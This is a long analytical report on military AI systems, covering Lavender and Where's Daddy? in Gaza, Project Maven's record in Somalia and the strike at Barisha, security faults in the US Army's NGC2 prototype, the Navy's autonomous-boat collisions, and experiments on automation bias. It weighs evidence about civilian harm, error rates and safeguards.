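1. Engineers gave Lavender data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned which features they shared. A book on such systems by the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, lists examples such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.
2. Lavender looked for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.
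3. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone above it became a potential target. At its peak the list held 37,000 people.
4. Other software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, tracked people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family's home.

Lavender began as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For junior militants, the only remaining identity check was that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. A senior officer called B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human" except as a stamp of approval.

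The army also limited how many civilians a strike could kill. One officer said the limit was 15 for each junior militant, and another said it was 20. Earlier practice had allowed none. The army several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in a strike on a senior commander.

In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF rejected this account. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of expected civilian harm.

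Part of the IDF's account is compatible with the testimony, because the IDF was describing what its rules require and the officers were describing what they did. A rule that nothing enforces is only an advisory safeguard. The IDF's denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to accept, because +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, "Colonel Yoav", described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, but that people made the final decisions. He was speaking before the war and had no reason to discredit the army.

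The officers also disagree about when the mass strikes on junior militants took place. Several describe them happening after the army approved Lavender's lists, two weeks into the war. One, called E., said they happened only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. If E. is right, the mass strikes were ending just as officers began adopting the lists automatically.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems. But it finds that people are unlikely to have analysed each target thoroughly because there were so many. Israel attacked roughly 25,000 targets in just over two months, more than four times as many as in its previous wars in Gaza, according to Just Security. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026)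 reports that, as of March 2026, Israel had never officially accepted that it had killed a civilian in an AI-assisted strike.

### How a 10% error rate scales

If a share *e* of the people on a list are there by mistake, a list of *N* people contains *N* × *e* mistakes:

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700.

That figure is uncertain because it comes from a sample. If staff checked 300 people, sampling error alone gives a plausible range of about 6.6% to 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

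The true number was probably higher for the full list, because officers moved the threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower score. At times a broader definition of a Hamas operative led Lavender to mark police officers and civil defence staff. Suppose, for illustration, that 20,000 people scored above the threshold in force when staff drew the sample, and that a lower one added 17,000 more, three in ten of them wrongly. The number of mistakes becomes

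20,000 × 0.10 + 17,000 × 0.30 = 7,100.

The list has not quite doubled, but the mistakes have gone from 2,000 to 7,100.

The 90% figure also depends on what the checkers counted as affiliation. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A checker using the same loose definition would have counted the identification of such an employee as correct.

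Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the army struck, so none of these figures is a death toll. But they show how little the human check could have corrected. B. said most mistakes happened when a militant had passed his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. A man's voice on that phone would pass the check. Fifty analysts could get through the whole list in about four hours at 20 seconds a name, but would have needed 74 ten-hour days at an hour a name.

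### Commanders' policy in Gaza

The high limit on civilian deaths per strike probably did more harm than Lavender's errors. One officer, A., gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. A hundred strikes on such houses would kill 1,010 civilians if Lavender had wrongly marked ten of the hundred men. Perfect software would prevent ten of the strikes and 110 of the deaths, about 11%, while a limit of five civilians per strike would prevent all 1,010.

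That limit seems to have been the only binding check in the process. According to B., it dropped from 15 to five after the first week, which made it very difficult for officers to attack because they could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. Commanders later raised it again. Even a strict limit depended on knowing who was in the house, and +972 Magazine reports that the software calculated this inaccurately.

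Still, the policy would hardly have been workable without software. In earlier wars the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and staff could check a few dozen names by hand. After 7 October it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as such a target, and only automation could supply tens of thousands of names. Yuval Abraham, an Israeli investigative journalist quoted in Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*, argues that AI let Israel get the results of carpet bombing while keeping the legitimacy of a data-driven campaign.

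RUSI blames any failure of accuracy "solely on human choices". It is right about responsibility, but engineers made some of those choices. They decided whose data to train on and built a tracker that alerted an officer when a man came home to his family.

Casualty records support the testimony about homes. According to United Nations figures cited by +972 Magazine, more than half of the people killed in the first month (6,120) belonged to 1,340 families. The figures do not show which strikes Lavender prompted, which the Gospel prompted, and which no software had proposed.

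### Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017 the Pentagon's Project Maven brought computer vision to Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before with the two years after, using strike records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Airwars builds those records from official statements, news reports, social media and internal military documents, according to The Intercept (2020). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts. The deaths per strike and the last column are calculated from those counts.

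| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 or more |

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this but do not show that Maven increased harm, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed.

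Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from an increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. Strikes had also begun to increase before Maven arrived. RWP (2018), a British research programme on remote warfare, counted 34 US drone strikes in Somalia in 2017, at least as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

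Strikes had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened those requirements by designating part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The old rule was a binding safeguard, because doubt stopped a strike by default. Loosening it would likely raise both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, whatever software the analysts used. In The Nation's *Death From Above*, a senior Somali security official said there was "not enough intelligence to justify kinetic strikes".

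The higher toll per strike could also be partly chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying rate had not changed, a gap at least that wide would appear roughly a quarter of the time.

Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews *Project Maven*, a history by the journalist Katrina Manson. According to the book, special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, so that it "may as well have been in a closet". A contractor later helped them get some use out of it, although more than half its detections were still wrong. The operators were therefore working without Maven for an unknown part of the two years "after Maven", which is the most serious problem for any causal reading of the study.

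The casualty counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 in the 37 incidents with fair evidence or official confirmation. The new study gives at least 104 deaths in about 40 strikes over four years alone, so either it includes allegations that Airwars had graded as weaker, or Airwars has revised its grades. Some of the strikes may not be American. *Back Again*, a 2023 analysis of the same database, found 329 likely US strikes, of which US Africa Command had claimed 245.

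The official US count of five confirmed civilian deaths over the same 18 years is probably much too low. After a strike in August 2018, Africa Command announced that it had killed four terrorists and no civilians, and after an internal review, it judged reports of civilian harm not credible. According to The Intercept (2019), that review raises doubts about how the command determines civilian casualties. Amnesty International also investigated the strike and interviewed seven people, including witnesses and some who knew the victims.

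A fair test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases. Later campaigns will be even harder to study. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and that it had counted at least 104 strikes in 2026 by 1 December.

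### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, American helicopters fired on a van. The blast killed two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and tore off the right arm of their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat, a farmer, told NPR (2019) that the cousins had been driving him home. Analysis of photographs of the shrapnel and the van supported his account.

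Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. As Shabibi retells it, most American surveillance was focused on the compound when the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack. Shabibi treats this vehicle as Barakat's van, and it may well have been. But according to NPR (2020), General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, called the van "one of the vehicles that displayed hostile intent", so there was apparently more than one such vehicle.

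The military's explanation for the strike changed over time. A few days after the raid, McKenzie said the van had come towards US forces. According to a broadcast carried by GPB, an official told NPR in November that initial reports said the van had fired on the helicopters. A June 2020 assessment concluded that the men were a threat because they had not heeded warning fire. Troops had fired two volleys near the village to keep civilians indoors. Barakat said he and his friends saw no such warning, and NPR (2023) found that the shots would have given little warning.

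The Pentagon rejected the claim of civilian harm, partly because photographs from NPR and Airwars lacked metadata, the time and place that a camera stores with a picture. According to Just Security, the military appears never to have required metadata before. Five years after the raid, US Central Command told NPR that a second review was "nearing the end". Shabibi writes that the military never released the results.

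If Manson's account is right, Maven made no error at Barisha, because the vehicle it detected was real. A detector of this kind cannot distinguish farmers from fighters. People decided that a van moving near a raid was hostile, as soldiers might with the white van in Santoro's example. The commander's approval was formally binding, since the helicopters attacked on his call, but the software had given him a target without identifying who was inside. A rule that required a hostile act, or a warning aimed at the van itself, would probably have saved the men, though it would also have given an attacker more time to reach the troops.

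### What the evidence can show about cause

The US military may not know whether it used AI in a particular strike. In February 2024 US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that computer vision had helped to identify threats. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed, a spokesperson first said there was no indication of it, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the AI-assisted strikes.

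Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. Accountability built into a system's architecture would at least close this gap, if the record included the software's output.

An investigator who blames a death on software has to establish that the software proposed the target, that the proposal influenced the decision, and that people working without it would have decided differently. Soldiers' testimony can help with the first two. An officer knows what he looked at and how long he took, and similar accounts from six people are better evidence than one. He knows less about the overall error rate or practice in other units, and he may overstate the software's role because a machine's decision is easier to live with than his own.

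Casualty counts show how many people died, when, and often where, but not why. The record of a child killed at home would be the same whether Lavender marked the wrong man or marked the right one and commanders accepted her death. Researchers can still use the counts to test general claims. If AI has made strikes more accurate, as supporters say, deaths per strike should fall when nothing else changes. That test is hard to apply in Somalia, where nearly everything else changed too.

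### The case that such tools can protect civilians

People without AI also make terrible mistakes, and some of these look easy for software to catch. In Ramadi, Iraq, in 2015, US forces killed a child after mistaking the child for "an unknown heavy object" on a drone feed. Reviewers who watched the same video on a 62-inch television could see that the object was a person, according to declassified files that Airwars examined. A program that searched every frame for people might have found the child in time.

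CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) gives broader evidence for this argument. Its analysts reviewed thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify specific mechanisms of civilian harm that AI might address. In one, a pilot linked information about a threat to the wrong place and hit civilians and friendly forces. Software could compare the two locations before the pilot releases a weapon. RUSI adds that a planning tool could estimate the likely civilian toll of each bomb and location faster than a person could.

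B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He has a point about anger, but commanders set the limits the mechanism worked within, and another officer, D., thought their policy had "an element of revenge".

The strongest case is for software that checks for reasons not to fire. In the last seconds before a strike, a detector could search for people around the target and hold the weapon if it found any, unless an officer overrode it. This safeguard would be binding, and a false alarm would usually only delay a planned strike. The evidence so far shows that the human errors are real, but it does not yet include a measured fall in civilian deaths from using such a tool.

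The best-known example, an American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, is also weaker than it sounds. The strike did not use Maven, and a member of the Maven team argued that AI would have saved the civilians. But the military's investigation found that trees and a courtyard overhang had blocked part of the view, and a detector cannot find people who don't appear in the video.

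Greater accuracy can also disappear into a larger number of strikes. If a tool multiplies strikes by *k*, total civilian deaths fall only if deaths per strike fall by more than

1 − 1/*k*.

Strikes in Somalia increased by a factor *k* of about 2.4, so deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep total deaths from rising. The tenfold increase that Maven reportedly made possible on the first day in Iran would require a 90% fall. A force that hit the same number of targets and spent the saved time checking them would keep the full benefit of any fall in deaths per strike. RUSI judges that the IDF instead used its systems to expand and speed up its targeting.

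## Failures found in trials, security reviews and front-line use

Researchers studying Gaza and Somalia could count the dead but could rarely connect a death to a piece of software. In trials, by contrast, engineers and soldiers watch the software fail, often on a known date and in a known version, but they can only guess what the same fault would have done in a war.

### A prototype without locks or logs

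Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's new battlefield network. It gathers data from soldiers, vehicles, drones and other sensors into one shared store, which commanders use through applications, some of which use AI. It replaces systems that mostly served one function each, such as artillery or supply. Defense News (2025) counts 17 of them. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Anduril said it had a prototype working in a field test eight weeks later.

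On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed an internal memo about it. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), which carries a Reuters report, describes three main faults:

- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need.
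- The system kept no log of what users did.
- It hosted other companies' applications that the Army had never assessed. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three more each had over 200 that somebody still had to examine.

Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy could probably get in and stay unnoticed. According to Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, which first reported the story, Chiulli also saw a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

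The three faults correspond closely to the three parts of architecture-level accountability: a named decision-maker, the required checks and a record of both. The prototype had no working version of any of these, so an investigator could not have found out who had misused a classified file.

Merging the old systems probably made the first fault worse. When artillery and supply ran on separate machines, a supply clerk's password opened only the supply system. Working across separate systems was slow and frustrating, but the separation was a crude form of access control, which the shared store removed.

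The number of applications matters for a similar reason. If each of *n* applications has a chance *p* of containing a hole that an enemy finds, the chance of at least one such hole is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Major General Patrick Ellis commands the 4th Infantry Division, which tested the prototype. In AFCEA's *The U.S. Army’s Next Generation Command and Control Is ‘Ready,’ Leader Says*, he recalls about eight applications at one major exercise and 30 to 40 or so at the next. If each application independently had a 1% chance of a security hole (a made-up figure), the chance of at least one hole would rise from 8% with eight applications to 33% with forty. If a hole in any one application exposes all the data, the network is only as secure as its weakest application.

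### What the makers and the Army replied

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That may well be true, because the vulnerabilities counted in the memo were in other companies' applications, but Palantir's response does not address the memo's points about access and logs.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, described the memo as part of the normal work of finding and mitigating weaknesses. He said the Army had built security in early, and officials said a test on 15 September went ahead without delay, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*. Collins (2025) reports in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* that Garciga said the Army addressed the issues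 immediately. *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, instead reports that most fixes took days or weeks and that one application still needed work.

An administrator can remove a bad application or cut the list of people with a login in an afternoon. Proper access rules take longer, because every record needs a label saying who may see it and every route to the data has to enforce that label. NGC2's design makes this easier because, as Ellis told The Washington Times (2025), "everything goes into the data layer", the shared store. A safeguard added there, where a built-in one would have been, covers every application at once.

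Logs are different because they cannot capture activity from before they started. A log that started in mid-September could not show who had used the system in August. If an intruder had got in over the summer, the log would have recorded only what the intruder did from mid-September on.

Garciga's claim that security came early is partly right. The Army added these protections before most units had the system, which is much better than adding them after a war has started. But Anduril had already shown the first prototype working by then, and the protections the memo describes should have been in the prototype's first specification.

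### What later tests found

The 4th Infantry Division then tested NGC2 in stages. The table draws on the U.S. Army's press briefing transcript, *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025); The Washington Times; GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026); DVIDS, the military's media service (2026); and DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026).

| Test | What the division tried | What failed or stayed untested |
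|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | One observer, one gun, one round | Almost everything about scale |
| November 2025 | Three guns, a drone, AI target recognition | The AI had a single, known target |
| December 2025 | Guns firing on the move under orders from headquarters | Artillery software could not calculate some missions |
| January–February 2026 | All four layers of the system | Testers had not pushed the communication links to their limit |
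| May 2026 | A whole division, under cyber and electromagnetic attack | No detailed results are public |
| July 2026 | Roughly 10,000 soldiers in the Mojave Desert | Overheating, dropped connections, incomplete data |

The most encouraging security result came from the July test. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the Army now scans and reviews the code of every application before admitting it. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected odd behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. The automatic isolation, a binding safeguard added late, worked as its designers intended.

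Isolating an application because of a false alarm would be riskier in combat than in an exercise, where soldiers can safely wait. A battery could lose its artillery software while under attack, and an enemy who learned what sets off the alarm could trigger it on purpose. Somebody close to the guns therefore needs a quick way to restore an isolated application, and must be personally accountable for the decision.

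The same conflict arose on a smaller scale with the tablets. An earlier version made troops repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders got the vendors to replace this with a single login and other controls in the background. The change was sensible, but it weakens the log, because anyone who picks up an unlocked tablet acts under its owner's name. There appears to be no public test of whether the logs can be used to reconstruct who did what.

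Joseph Welch, the official in charge of the programme, said in November 2025 that the Army could approve new software for the network in days, when it used to take up to a year. Whether this is progress or the "rush" Chiulli complained about depends on how many problems the faster review catches. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports another $93.6 million in contracts for applications, so reviewers will have more software to check.

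Ellis says that in July the volume of artillery fire rose by 60% and processing a target took less than four minutes. Like the figures for Maven, these measure output and don't show how many of the targets were the right ones.

The Army is expanding the system anyway. It has begun giving III Armored Corps the communication links and computers, and planned to start sending software to I Corps in October (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). GAO found that the Army aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032 but has neither a detailed schedule nor an estimate of the full cost. Congress considered a blunter safeguard in a draft of the 2026 defence bill, which would have withheld half of the development money until the Army had shown that the system worked, according to The Washington Times.

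### The boats that collided

In July 2025 the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one stalled. Reuters reports that while officials were working on a software glitch, a second boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, and the moving one was BlackSea's, according to DroneXL (2025). Video confirms the collision, and *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes the second boat approaching at high speed and riding up after hitting a wave.

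A few weeks earlier, the captain of a support boat was thrown into the water during another test. The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database, reports that the boat capsized and attributes both accidents to AI system malfunctions.

The causes are less certain than the events. Reuters relied on a dozen people familiar with the programme, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions about the cause. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025), summarising the Reuters report, also cites communication failures, human error and poor coordination between onboard and external software. One company built the hull and its controls, and another could supply the program that steered it, so a command that was correct in one program might mean something else in the other.

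Whether stopping is a safe state for a boat with a software fault depends on its surroundings. A boat alone on a calm sea can stop safely, but one in a group of fast boats becomes an obstacle. At 30 knots a boat covers about 15 metres a second, so if its software takes ten seconds to register that a neighbour has stopped, it travels about 150 metres in that time. The second boat needed its own means of detecting an obstacle and a rule that made it slow down or turn. Nobody has said publicly whether it lacked these or whether they failed.

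The public record shows changes to contracts and personnel, but no engineering change. Dawn (2025) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris defended the product's safety in a statement carried by StratNews Global. Some of the programme's leaders were dismissed, and a senior Pentagon official raised concerns with the Navy.

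Meanwhile, the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was producing dozens of boats a month. An update could fix a software fault in all of them, but if the boats lacked a sensor, each month of production added dozens more to refit.

### Jamming, weather and the missing fallback

In Ukraine, both armies jam signals along the front. A typical attack drone navigates by satellite positioning and uses a radio link to send video to its pilot and receive commands. A jammer blocks either signal with noise. A spoofer transmits false positioning signals, and the drone flies to the wrong place with no sign of a fault.

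Engineers have used AI to replace both the navigation signal and the pilot's radio link. For navigation, software compares the ground below with stored images, much as early Tomahawks did. For the last part of an attack, the pilot marks a target on the video, and the software keeps the drone heading for that patch of the image after the link is lost. Some drones replace the radio link without AI by trailing a fibre-optic cable.

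Image-based guidance resists jamming but needs a clear view. Fog and rain hide the target, and snow makes a field look different from stored images taken in summer. The reported accuracy of Maven, a different system, fell by about half in bad weather, which suggests how steep the decline can be.

Hit rates for AI-guided drones can hide these effects. A maker may quote the share that hit after the software locked on to a target, while a commander cares about the share of all drones launched:

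hits per launch = chance of reaching the area × chance of a lock × chance of a hit after the lock.

With invented numbers, the same drone gives these results:

| Conditions | Reaches the area | Locks on | Hits after the lock | Hits per launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, little jamming | 90% | 90% | 80% | 65% |
| Clear, heavy jamming | 50% | 90% | 80% | 36% |
| Fog, heavy jamming | 50% | 30% | 80% | 12% |

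An advertiser could truthfully claim 80% in all three cases. Few reliable public figures from Ukraine separate the effects of weather from those of jamming, so claims about a drone's success need to include the conditions on the day.

When a drone loses its signals, it follows a rule set before launch. The rule is often to return home, but without satellite positioning the drone may be unable to find its way. If it lands, the enemy may capture it, and it can hover only until its battery runs out. A drone that has locked on to a target can continue the attack, but its pilot can no longer call it off if a civilian walks into view.

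A designer could limit that last option by making the pilot's approval expire. The drone might abandon the attack ten seconds after losing the link, or on leaving an approved area. The area limit depends on positioning, which the jammer may have blocked, whereas the time limit needs only a clock. Either limit would be binding and would sometimes spare a real target. The limit has to be installed before take-off, because the drone can't receive updates once it loses the link.

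NGC2 has a similar dependence. In the November 2025 test, drone video went to the cloud, where AI models analysed it. If the link to the cloud fails, target recognition stops unless a computer near the front can run the models. The Army requires equipment that works without the cloud, but after the test in early 2026, the evaluators still listed how the data layer and cloud behave on broken connections as a subject for future tests.

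In July some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform. Others had kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use the tablets. Whiteboards are a good backup for maps, but not for calculating artillery fire. Ellis had said in December that he would take none of the older systems to the July exercise, and III Armored Corps is handing in its old network equipment as the new equipment arrives. This saves money and weight but removes the alternative that soldiers already know how to use.

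### The case for fielding early

Secretary of the Army Dan Driscoll argues in *Army leaders* (U.S. Army, 2026) that the biggest risk to national defence is "not moving fast enough". In written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, a Palantir executive called for a "field-to-learn" approach, in which forces deploy software quickly and improve it in real conditions. Palantir profits when forces buy early, but that does not make the argument wrong.

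Its best support is the list of faults that nobody would have thought to cover when writing the requirements. Antennas overheated in the desert until soldiers draped them with T-shirts soaked in iced water. An earlier set of Army radio equipment needed waterproofing after units took it through mud and forest. One unit kept its supply status on a piece of ration-box cardboard behind a radio, where no software could read it.

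A force that can repair its equipment quickly may be safer than one whose equipment was better on arrival, especially when the enemy adapts. A radio that took six years to specify and build has to face a jammer redesigned last month. General Christopher LaNeve, then the acting Army chief of staff, told reporters in July that failures in the desert were good, and that the Army would drop anything that did not perform as advertised.

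How much harm this approach causes depends on how many units have the system. Suppose a fault has to occur *k* times before anyone recognises it. It then goes on occurring while engineers prepare and deliver the repair:

total occurrences = *k* + *n* × *h* × *r*,

where *n* is the number of units, *h* the rate per unit per day and *r* the repair time in days. If the fault hits each unit once in 100 days and the repair takes 15 days, five units suffer it about 0.75 more times and 500 units about 75 more times. Early fielding is therefore easiest to defend with a few units, in exercises, where one occurrence costs an afternoon.

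In 1991, new Patriot software reached Dhahran 15 days after the Israeli warning. That was fast for military software, but it arrived one day after the first American failure, which killed 28 people. Quick repair would have been an excellent policy there if that first failure had been less deadly.

### Faults that repair could not reach

U.S. Air Force guidance on cybersecurity says that rescuing a weak system is "significantly harder" and far more costly than building a strong one, but it supports this with an analogy to frosting a collapsing cake rather than with data. The trials allow a more specific answer about how hard repair is, because some faults needed only a better part, while others lay in how the parts depended on one another.

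| Fault | Repair or redesign | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in single applications | Repair | Engineers can patch or remove one application |
| Repeated passwords | Repair | Vendors changed the login |
| Missing types of artillery mission | Repair | Programmers can add the calculations |
| Overheating antennas | Repair, if better parts exist | The rest of the network can stay as it is |
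| Boat stalling | Repair, if a software glitch was the whole cause | An update can reach every boat |
| Every user able to see everything | Redesign | Every record needs a label, and every route must obey it |
| No log of users' actions | Redesign | Applications must report each action, and past actions are lost |
| AI that needs a distant cloud | Redesign | Units need local computers and their own copies of the models |
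| Boat hitting a stopped neighbour | Redesign, if it had no independent sensing | Hull, sensors and two companies' software must work together |
| Drone without a second way to navigate | Redesign | It needs another sensor, more computing power and room for both |

The Army says it dealt with most of the memo's findings within weeks, so the entries on open access and missing logs can be challenged. Redesigning a prototype can be that quick, especially if it has a shared data store where a single check covers everything. The same change would be far harder once 15 divisions and corps were on the network and dozens of companies' applications relied on open access. Other faults can be fixed after soldiers find them, but access controls, logging and fallbacks should be in the first version.

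The artillery software is a borderline case. Programmers began with rocket missions in July 2025 and kept adding guns and ammunition until the work outgrew its original scope. Each addition was a repair, but enough of them can make a rebuild necessary. The software also still relied on weather data from a system more than 15 years old, which was difficult to bring into NGC2 securely.

### What a test can measure

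A single failure proves that a fault exists, but a run of successes is much weaker evidence that a system is reliable. Anduril publicised a live-fire exercise in which soldiers fired 26 artillery missions with its software. Even if all 26 went perfectly, the true failure rate could be as high as 11%, because a system with that rate would still complete 26 missions without a failure about one time in twenty. As with Patriot, proving a low failure rate would take far more trials than anyone runs, all on the same version, because a new release can bring new faults. The artillery software was tested in November and was due to move from its eighth release to its ninth within the month.

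Test failures also don't show how often a system will fail in combat. The division met 11 of its 13 main objectives in December 2025, but this 85% success rate doesn't measure the system's reliability because Ellis had deliberately chosen "massively aspirational" tasks, including some for code that was not due until January. The boats' failure rate can't be calculated from their two accidents because the number of hours they ran without trouble is not public.

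Trial results can look worse because soldiers new to the equipment make mistakes that trained crews would avoid, or better because range conditions are favourable. Before the November test, engineers spent a week training the AI to recognise old vehicles on the firing range as tanks, and it then recognised one. The test showed that a detection could travel through the network and start a fire mission, but not that the model could tell a tank from another vehicle, such as a bus.

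Tests also leave out conditions that testers can't yet simulate. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) describes how a simulation team supplied extra units and message traffic to load the network in July 2026. The team's director said the Army was still developing ways to simulate complex failures of the network itself, and hoped to have a better model by the next experiment.

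A count of failed tests misses systems that were not ready to be tested. In fiscal year 2024 the Air Force postponed an operational assessment of its own cloud-based command software because of "software immaturity", according to *Advanced Battle Management System*, a report from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E). Such a count would make that software look better than NGC2, whose faults are known because the Army kept testing it.

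## Experiments on people who supervise machines

Human approval is the safeguard that armed forces most often add to AI, and the trials of NGC2 and the Navy's boats barely tested it. Accident inquiries are also a poor measure of it, because they usually follow a loss. In an experiment, researchers decide when the machine will be wrong, so they can count how often people notice. Experiments are less realistic, though, because nobody's life is at risk and most of the volunteers are civilians.

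### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. After five practice rounds with feedback, the volunteers had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most of their answers, an adviser gave its own answer, and the volunteers could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its answer was correct.

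People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. Volunteers who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers on the AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

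The 23% includes switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so it isn't a rate of mistakes. The volunteers also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, hardly better than chance, and someone who is guessing does no worse by following random advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who follows a machine's advice than about how much harm results.

### A robot that disagreed at random

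*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment using a task that people could do fairly well. In a simulated drone mission, eight aerial photographs appeared for 650 milliseconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

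| | Students in a laboratory (135) | Online volunteers (423) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Its appearance hardly mattered, since even a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box led people to change 65% of theirs. They were somewhat more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

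Whether this was over-trust depends on what people could reasonably believe about the robot. Suppose a person is right with probability *a* and an independent adviser with probability *b*. When the two disagree, the probability that the adviser is right is

*b*(1 − *a*) / [*b*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *b*)].

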